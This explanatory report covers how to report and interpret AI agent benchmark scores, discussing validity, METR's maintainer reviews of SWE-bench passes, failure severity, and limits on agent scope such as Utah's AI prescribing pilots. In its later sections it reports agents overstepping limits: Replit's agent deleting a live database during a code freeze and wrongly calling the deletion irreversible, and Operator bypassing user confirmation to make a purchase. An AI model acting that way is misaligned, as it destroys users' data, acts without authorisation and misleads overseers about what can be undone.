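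The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older exam-style benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents or identified its container by a fingerprint of the contents. Without a fingerprint, a name such as "latest" can later refer to different software. This pilot had one scorer and covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, several of which are old, so it is weak evidence about how developers report scores now. But it shows what information a reader may be unable to find.

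The errors and omissions described above suggest what a report needs to include:

1. What the score is meant to measure, such as a complete agent or a model across several scaffolds.
2. The version of the benchmark, the tasks used, and the reason for leaving any out.
3. The exact model, its settings and the date of the run, since companies can change the model behind a name.
4. The scaffold's version, instructions and tools, the exact environment, and the limits on steps, tokens, time and memory.
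5. The grader's version, its known error rates, and the share of runs it graded.
6. The number of tasks, groups of related tasks and runs per task.
7. The success rate with its 95% interval, and pass@k or pass^k if the intended use involves several attempts.
8. For a comparison, the task-by-task difference with its own interval.
9. The cost in tokens, money and time.
10. Counts of each kind of failure, and records that show whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took each action.
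11. The checks for contamination and cheating, and what they found.

For the made-up comparison above, "B beats A by 3 points" would become "B passed 73% of 500 tasks, with one run per task (95% interval 69% to 77%). This was 3.0 points more than A on the same tasks (95% interval 0.4 to 5.6)", followed by the details of the test.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that records of the runs can also reveal dangerous actions that a score alone hides. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail as well, with the results of manual reviews, any unstated requirements that the tests impose, and a second score on the soundest tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for instance, gave a score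 of 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing how the company had chosen or checked the tasks, so outsiders could not judge what the score meant.

Most of this information is easy to provide, because the software that runs a test can record it automatically. Repeated runs take more resources, but not every test needs many. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks a good start for a team developing a new agent, because early changes tend to have large effects. A developer who wants to claim a 2-point improvement in a mature agent needs far more evidence.

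## What a score on narrow tasks shows about other work

A full report can establish that an agent passed 80% of a benchmark's tasks, give or take a few points. Most people who read it want to know something else, such as whether the agent could fix the bugs in their own company's software. To get from "passes 80% of these tasks" to "can do this kind of work", they have to accept four premises:

1. The recorded passes are real, so the agent did complete about 80% of the tasks.
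2. It completed them by using the ability that the test's designers meant to measure.
3. The tasks represent the kind of work in question.
4. The agent performs as well under working conditions as it did in the test.

The interval around a score allows only for luck, so it would be just as narrow if all four premises were false.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they have to infer personality traits from tests. A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers meant it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models, and treats validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a particular claim. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified may be good evidence that an agent can repair small faults in Python programs, but poor evidence that it can do a software engineer's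 job.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out three kinds of evidence that an agent test is valid. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity concerns whether scores rise and fall with an outside measure of the same ability, such as an employer's judgement. The third kind concerns whether scores agree with results from tests of related abilities and not with results from tests of unrelated ones.

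Benchmark builders often provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers argued that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review is weaker evidence about today's agent tests because it mostly predates them and left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

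A word like "success" can also cover several abilities. Im points out that in customer service it combines whether the agent handled the request, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to make a change at all. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a single pass rate can't show which ones it did badly on.

### Whether the passes are real, and how the agent earned them

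Testers can check whether passing answers are correct by having people regrade a sample. Some benchmarks do well on this check, but OpenAI's audits found faulty tasks in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified and about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. A reader who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them, so the premise that passing answers are correct is the easiest to repair.

Testers can check whether agents used the intended ability by closing the shortcuts and seeing whether the success rate falls. In Thaman's experiment it hardly fell, which suggests that those agents had mostly solved the tasks without shortcuts. The main objection to this test is that nobody can stop a model from remembering a solution it saw in training.

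Most tasks also need several abilities, and an agent can fail because it lacks one that the task wasn't meant to test. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answers, in formats that some models have trouble producing. They recommend testing such side skills separately and letting a model try again after a formatting mistake. If it then passes, the first failure was evidence about its formatting, not about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

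### What SWE-bench Verified is a sample of

There is good reason to think SWE-bench Verified represents real work, though only some kinds of it, because every task began with a reported problem and ended with a repair that the project accepted. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django, and over 80% come from the five largest of the twelve projects. About half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier.

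Most of the changes are small. Human fixes average 5 changed lines for tasks that reviewers thought would take less than 15 minutes, and 14 lines for those between 15 minutes and an hour. Reviewers estimated that only three tasks in the benchmark would take over four hours. These estimates may be too low, since engineers who tried four of the "less than 15 minutes" tasks for METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks are too few to settle this, and the engineers may not have known the projects well.

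This mix affects what a score means for anyone whose work is different. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the Django tasks and 60% of the others. If Django makes up half of the benchmark, the agent scores 75%, but a company that doesn't use Django should expect something closer to 60%. The agent might do even worse on the company's own code, because that code wasn't in the model's training data and all twelve projects probably were. How much this familiarity helps is uncertain.

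The work may also include kinds of tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Suppose 40% of a team's jobs resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, and the agent would complete 80% of those, or 32% of all the team's jobs. The score doesn't directly measure performance on the other 60%, so the agent's overall success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Running more benchmark tasks would make the 80% estimate more precise but would hardly narrow that range. The team would learn more from trying the agent on a few dozen of its other jobs.

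Brand and Denain still say that a very high score on the benchmark would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help. The tasks support this claim much better than the much broader claim that a model "can do software engineering".

The same mismatch exists outside programming. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US government's catalogue of occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to kinds of work, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields accounted for only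 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, because benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and results that a program can verify. They also note that the imbalance may not be a pure loss, because people in every field use software. An agent that writes good programs may therefore be useful to an accountant. But the benchmark measures only programming, so someone would have to test separately whether the agent understands the accounts.

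### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The fourth premise concerns working conditions. Even when a change to an open-source project passes the tests, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the project's main code. In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which maintainers made this decision about agents' work on SWE-bench Verified.

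METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The study covered five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. About 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31, which had failed, for a separate check. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which their projects had merged years before.

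METR tried to make the reviews realistic. The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website where these projects do their real reviewing, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each repair. METR did not tell them who or what had written a change, though they may have recognised some of the human repairs. It removed stray debugging files that agents had left behind and asked the maintainers not to object if a change came without new tests, both of which favoured the agents.

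The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although all of them had originally been merged. The 32% they rejected show how much such decisions depend on the reviewer, the available information and the standards at the time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model passed the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accepted its work on 24%, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 24/68, or 35%. The gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate would then be 25 points instead of 36.

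After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting changes over minor details, METR also asked them how far each change had got towards something they could merge. It then counted every change that was at least 80% of the way there as a success. This was a fairly low bar, which about 85% of the human repairs met, but the agents' results were still about half their test scores.

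The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke something else in the project.
- The change didn't properly solve the reported problem.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. So part of the gap between passing the test and being accepted comes from weak tests, where the first premise fails. The rest comes from requirements that the benchmark was not designed to measure.

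The reasons for failure also changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models of the time.

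### How far METR's result reaches

METR says it is not claiming that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The 47 human repairs had already been through that process, so the study didn't compare people and agents on equal terms. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions.

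The study also used one scaffold and part of one benchmark, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, and current models are much stronger, so the 24-point gap is not a reliable estimate for them. METR also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this result is shaky. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that led the field at their release.

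METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, reported a smaller, earlier study. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects and passed the human-written tests on 38% of runs. METR staff read 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. The four passing changes all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

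METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four unmergeable changes. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so these changes could still save time. The 26-minute estimate is very rough, but it shows why a rejection shouldn't count as proof that the agent's work was worthless.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes meant to improve software performance. Projects merged 41% of the agents' changes and 80% of the humans'. But when the researchers measured 30 merged changes, only 18 delivered the intended improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In most cases, the tests submitted with the changes also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown an improvement. For this kind of work, measuring speed directly would give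 better evidence than a maintainer's approval.

### Why METR and OpenAI disagree about rejected work

METR's calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such changes on 27 tasks, and they would have merged a failing change on only one task (3.7%). OpenAI, by contrast, found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited in the same benchmark.

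Most of the difference arises because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so they are more common among such tasks. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks. Brand and Denain's review shows the same effect. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 of those 40 (35%) invalid, but estimated that only 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid.

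OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted badly designed tasks, whether or not a particular agent had solved the problem. METR counted tasks on which an agent's rejected change was good enough to merge. If an agent writes a bad repair for a task with an unfair test, the task is faulty but the agent still deserves to fail. If the repair works but is too untidy to merge, METR would not count it as wrongly rejected.

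METR's sample is small and wasn't random. If it had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Even that rate wouldn't close the gap between tests and maintainers. For the model with a 60% test score, if maintainers accepted 19% of the changes that failed the tests, its adjusted acceptance rate would rise from 35% to about 46%, still about 14 points below its test score.

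### Research questions without a grader

SWE-bench Verified gives agents a defined problem to solve. In research, however, much of the work is deciding what to try, what would count as an answer and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that do well on checkable tasks can also make these decisions.

The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so they could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the characters that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, additional credits for experiments,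 and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the scaffold. Most of the researchers' collaborators (9 of 11) had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. This result is evidence that success on narrow engineering tasks carries over to longer and messier engineering.

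The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that type could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

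The agents could ask an AI reviewer for feedback, but in fifteen rounds it never recommended accepting their papers. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, and most of the same problems appeared. This makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused them. But the evidence comes from only two research questions, and the graders had already chosen their own approach and knew that an AI had written the papers. The study's leaders also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the design or the interpretation.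 They released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can judge.

Good scores on a benchmark where agents improve a fixed measure, such as a program's speed, can support a prediction that the agents will manage the engineering in a research project, but not that they will choose a good experiment, because the benchmark's designers have already made that choice. How much this limit matters for AI research depends on how much progress at leading laboratories comes from open-ended research rather than from improving well-defined measures, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know.

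### What narrow scores can do

A narrow score can still be useful for comparing agents or following their progress. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. METR says its study is a reason to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence about real usefulness, not a reason to stop using them to compare models.

Different measures of progress also tend to agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration that October. This agreement is evidence that both measures track something general, but it is weaker evidence about usefulness at work, because both rely heavily on automatically graded tasks and could share the same bias.

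A ranking can still be wrong if agents differ in something the tests don't measure. METR used its maintainers' decisions to recalculate the models' time horizons. GPT-5's time horizon was slightly longer than Claude Opus 4's under the benchmark's tests (39 minutes to 35) but shorter under the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes to 4). These estimates are too imprecise to establish which model was better, but the reversal is what one would expect if GPT-5's weakness was code quality.

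Builders can also extend their graders to cover more of what matters at work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for it and specified what they would require before merging a solution. The agent receives the project's rules on testing and style along with the task. The grader runs tests, checks that the change stays within scope, and uses a language model to judge qualities such as readability. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

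In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But the code violated the maintainer's requirements, because a later change to where the function sends warnings would redirect only the first line.

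When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved to a newer version. Providing the rules was evidently not enough to make agents meet maintainers' standards every time. It may still have helped a lot, but measuring this would take a second set of runs without the rules. In pilot runs for the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit to an approach too early. They told the agents to explore for longer, but this had little effect.

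When a job is as narrow as the test, the score may be all an employer needs. Suppose a company wants to convert 10,000 settings files to a new format and has a program that can check every setting in a converted file. It picks 300 files at random, and the agent converts 294 of them correctly. The passes are real if the checking program is sound, the random sample represents the whole job, and the company can use exactly the same agent and scaffold for the remaining files. It doesn't matter which ability the agent used, as long as it can do the same thing again. The company can expect a success rate of about 98%, probably between 96% and 99%. Around 200 of the 10,000 files will be wrong, and the checking program can find them for a person to fix.

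## How limits on a task change the cost of failure

An agent that converts 2% of a company's settings files wrongly does little harm if a checking program finds the bad files before anyone uses them. No bank would use an agent that got 2% of transfers wrong, even though its success rate would be the same. A success rate measures how often an agent fails, not the severity of its failures. Severity, meaning how much harm a failure does, depends largely on what the agent can reach and how soon somebody notices the failure.

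Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that manage files with the same 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has permanently deleted shared documents twice and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

### The average cost of a failure

The average cost of an agent's failures per task is the sum of each kind of failure's probability multiplied by its cost. If a capped agent fails on 10% of its tasks and no failure can cost more than $20, its failures cost at most $2 per task on average. Suppose an uncapped agent fails on only 1% of its tasks, and most of those failures also cost $20, but one run in 10,000 loses $1 million. Those rare losses cost an average of $100 per task, while the ordinary failures add about 20 cents.

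| | Capped agent | Uncapped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 99% |
| True average loss per task | Up to $2 | About $100 |
| Average loss in a test without a disaster | Up to $2 | About $0.20 |

A test of 500 runs has a 95% chance of containing no disaster. If none occurs, the uncapped agent would look more accurate and much cheaper, even though it costs about 50 times as much.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses occur. Over 10,000 tasks, the capped agent will cost about $20,000 at most. The uncapped agent has a 37% chance of avoiding disaster and costing about $2,000, and a 63% chance of losing at least $1 million. A large company might absorb that loss or insure against it, but a small one might go bankrupt. The small company could sensibly refuse the uncapped agent even if that agent cost less on average.

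### How Rabanser and colleagues measure severity

Most agent tests can't put a dollar figure on each failure, so Rabanser and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. They define risk as

risk = P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

The risk is the chance that the agent breaks a rule during a task, multiplied by the average severity of the tasks in which it does. The safety score is 1 minus the risk.

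A language model, GPT-4o, checks the record of each run for broken rules and scores each error from 0 to 10. The researchers convert the scores into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Only the worst error in a task counts, so that a run with many small errors doesn't look worse than one with a single severe error.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, and eight of the violations are low severity, one is medium and one is high. The average severity is 0.35, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035. An agent with 14 low-severity violations and no others would have the same risk. Most companies would prefer the 14 low-severity violations if the single high-severity one meant losing a database.

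The two agents tie because the scale counts a high-severity violation only four times as much as a low-severity one. In the dollar example, the disaster cost 50,000 times as much as an ordinary failure. The scale shows which kinds of violation an agent commits, but a company needs its own cost figures to compare risks.

A violation counts even if it does no harm. If an airline's agent skips the identity check because a caller gives a booking reference, and the caller is the customer, no harm is done. But someone who guessed a reference could get into an account the same way.

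On τ-bench's airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to break the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and severe ones, such as exposing a customer's data without authorisation, were rare.

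Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score 0.99 for safety under their formula. They recommend setting a separate, hard limit on any deterioration in safety, whatever the agent's other scores.

These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers list as a limitation. They also come from few tasks. Running each of the 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs per model, which is enough to find common violations but too few to measure rare ones.

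### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent completes a test without a single severe failure, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is r and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no severe failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

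When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no severe failures in n test runs, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its severe failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 500 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 600 severe failures a year for a company that used the agent 100,000 times a year. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

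Testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that some industries need. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation standards also require more rigorous development as the possible harm increases.

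The rule can make agents seem more reliable than the evidence supports, because 500 runs often aren't 500 independent tests. If testers run 50 tasks ten times each, and severe failures depend mainly on the task, the evidence is closer to what 50 independent runs would provide, and a severe failure rate of about 6% is still possible. Repeating the same tasks also can't reveal a failure that only occurs in a situation missing from the test.

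Testers may also miss severe failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader notices only half of an agent's severe failures and reports none in 500 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, rather than 0.6%.

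Limiting what a failure can cost helps much more than adding tests. If no failure can cost more than L, then after n runs without a failure, unseen failures could raise the average cost of a task by as much as 3L/n. After 500 such runs, that is 12 cents if L is $20 and $6,000 if L is $1 million. Reducing the $6,000 to 12 cents through testing alone would take 25 million runs without a failure.

### Four limits and what they assume

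Narrow scope can reduce harm in four main ways, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

An agent with fewer permissions can do less damage. If an airline's refund tool can only return what the customer in the conversation paid, no single refund can cost the airline more than that. This assumes that software enforces the limit, that the agent has no other route to the money, and that the remaining actions are fairly harmless.

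Even an agent that can only talk may cause a loss. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to attend a family funeral, and the airline then refused him the discount. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's advice and ordered it to pay damages.

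Reversible actions are safer because someone can undo a mistake. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, the airline can restore it from a backup. But this only helps if the backup works, somebody notices the mistake in time, and its effects haven't spread outside the database. If another customer has already bought the seat, restoring the booking leaves two people with the same seat.

Mistakes are easy to detect quickly when the correct answer is known. For settings files, a program can check every file before anyone uses it. Refunds are harder to check, because an airline with a program that could calculate the right refund for every customer would have little need for the agent. An airline is more likely to have a few general checks, such as that the refund doesn't exceed the ticket price. Those checks would catch a refund of $2,400 on a $240 ticket, but not a refund of $240 to a customer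 who was owed nothing.

Human approval can stop a mistake before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why coding assistants have become popular even though they are unreliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without human review. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of its failures, the rate of uncaught failures drops from 10% to 1% of tasks. That assumes the reviewer has enough time and information, and catches serious mistakes at least as often as trivial ones.

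The agent must also be unable to act without approval. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, once bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. A payment system that released money only after the user confirmed would have prevented this, whatever the agent did.

### Small mistakes repeated many times

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total loss. Suppose an airline's agent handles a million refunds a year and pays $20 too much in 1% of them. Those errors cost the airline $200,000 a year. The agent's permissions don't prevent them, because it is allowed to pay refunds. The airline could in principle reverse the payments, but it would have to ask 10,000 customers for $20 back.

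An agent that misreads one clause of an airline's policy may make the same mistake with every customer the clause applies to. If 100 clerks served those customers instead, one clerk's misreading would affect only about 1% of them.

A daily limit on refunds would stop a sudden surge, but small overpayments spread over time could stay below it. Random checks are better at finding these. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a careful check of 300 random refunds has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The same check has only a 3% chance of finding a problem that occurs once in 10,000 refunds, so preventing rare disasters requires limits on what the agent can do.

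### The database that Replit's assistant deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who ran an online community for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

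Lemkin told the agent to change nothing without human approval. That is about as narrow as an instruction can be, but no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

The damage was probably easier to reverse than Lemkin thought. The agent told him that the deletion was irreversible, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes, and Masad said there were backups. A way to undo mistakes is much less useful if users rely on the agent to tell them whether it exists.

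Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing how severe the agent's failures were, and whether it still obeyed the rule when the rule was worded differently, could have revealed this problem before release. Such tests might have revealed it if the agent broke the rule fairly often. But if the agent deleted a database only once in 1,000 sessions, a 500-session test would have had a 61% chance of missing the problem. Removing the agent's access to live data would have prevented it from deleting that data, however rarely it broke the rule.

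In 2026, agents taking security tests with a limited scope reached real outside systems. A task's wording does not restrict what an agent can do, so anyone estimating the harm from a failure should start from the agent's access, however small the task looks.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah relies on much stronger limits. Nolla Health has permission to let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit for one year, ending October 5, 2027. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to select a treatment, and it can select only treatments the company has approved in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The system may not prescribe drugs taken by mouth. It must turn away patients or refer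 them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
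3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The state's own description is stricter about the first stage, when two physicians must approve each prescription, and looser about the later stages, when reviews are weekly and then monthly. In both versions, after the first stage, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before a physician sees it. Review then no longer prevents the mistake, but it can help somebody correct it sooner.

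To move past the first stage, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have turned away or referred. If it agrees on 95 of 100 patients, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. With the same agreement rate on 500 patients, the range would be about 93% to 97%. Either sample is large enough to detect a system that physicians would often overrule.

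These samples are much too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 100 patients has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%. The case for the pilot's safety therefore rests mainly on the short list of low-risk drugs, which limits the harm from choosing the wrong cream but not from mistaking a more serious condition for acne.

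The evidence is even weaker for patients the system should refuse. If 2% of 500 applicants are pregnant and the system catches all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. Utah also has outside auditors test the system's safeguards, and they can try far more of these cases than a small pilot would supply. But neither the software nor a reviewing physician can act on a pregnancy that the patient doesn't know about.

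Another of Utah's pilots, Doctronic's system for renewing existing prescriptions, shows why it matters how cases are spread across medications. At first, the system could move to lighter review after 250 renewals in total, but the state changed this to 250 in each group of medications. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, each would have had 25, and a group with no errors in 25 renewals could still have an error rate of up to 11%. With no errors in 250 renewals, that limit falls to 1.2%.

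### Is a physician's decision the correct answer?

Utah's 95% requirement treats the physicians' decisions as the ground truth. But two good physicians may choose different creams for the same patient, and both may be right. According to an early State of Utah report on the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the system's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests its decisions were about as conventional as another clinician's, but it doesn't show that they were correct, because clinicians can share a mistake.

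Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. How to interpret that figure depends partly on whether the clinicians saw the recommendation before deciding, because physicians who see it first may be inclined to accept it. A more independent test would have them choose a treatment first and then compare it with the system's recommendation.

The required agreement varies between pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion, another company that renews prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Nolla's lower threshold makes sense if there are more reasonable ways to start a treatment than to continue one, but it leaves room for mistakes as well as reasonable disagreement.

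An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A 5% disagreement rate could reflect disputes over the strength of a cream or prescriptions that would injure people. Utah has assessed severity separately for Doctronic. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, reviewers rated reported incidents on a published medical risk scale, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more useful for judging safety than the agreement rate alone, though they cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

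Physicians have also questioned the supervision of these pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board's AI working group meets regularly with the state's AI office to discuss proposed pilots.

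The state also sets rules for what happens after a mistake, since nobody can be sure that the system's decisions are right. Companies in these pilots must report a severe reaction within 24 hours, and a physician then goes back to reviewing every prescription. The companies must also carry insurance or set aside their own funds for claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm.

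### What tighter limits give up

Tighter limits on a task reduce the harm from failures and strengthen the evidence, but they also exclude people who need help. The Utah pilot excludes everyone under 18, although acne is especially common among teenagers. It also excludes people with severe acne, who may need treatment most. Nolla hopes that handling routine cases will give dermatologists more time for difficult ones, but patients with difficult cases will benefit only if it does.

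The State of Utah's report describes the Doctronic system as generally overcautious, "which is good". That is reasonable for an early trial, since an unnecessary referral is usually less harmful than a bad prescription. But a system that referred every patient to a physician would save no time, even though it would never make a prescribing error. A pilot's results should therefore include the share of patients the system treats.

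A company can make a rough estimate of when wider powers are worth the risk. Suppose giving an agent more power would save an extra b dollars per task, but would let a failure cost up to L. After n clean runs, unseen failures could cost up to 3L/n per task. Testing alone therefore justifies the wider powers only if

n > 3L/b

If the extra saving is $2 per task and a failure could cost $100,000, the company needs 150,000 test runs without a failure. Limiting the loss to $1,000 reduces that number to 1,500. This rule is cautious because it assumes the highest failure rate compatible with the tests. A company may have other good evidence that severe failures are rarer, such as years of experience with a similar system.

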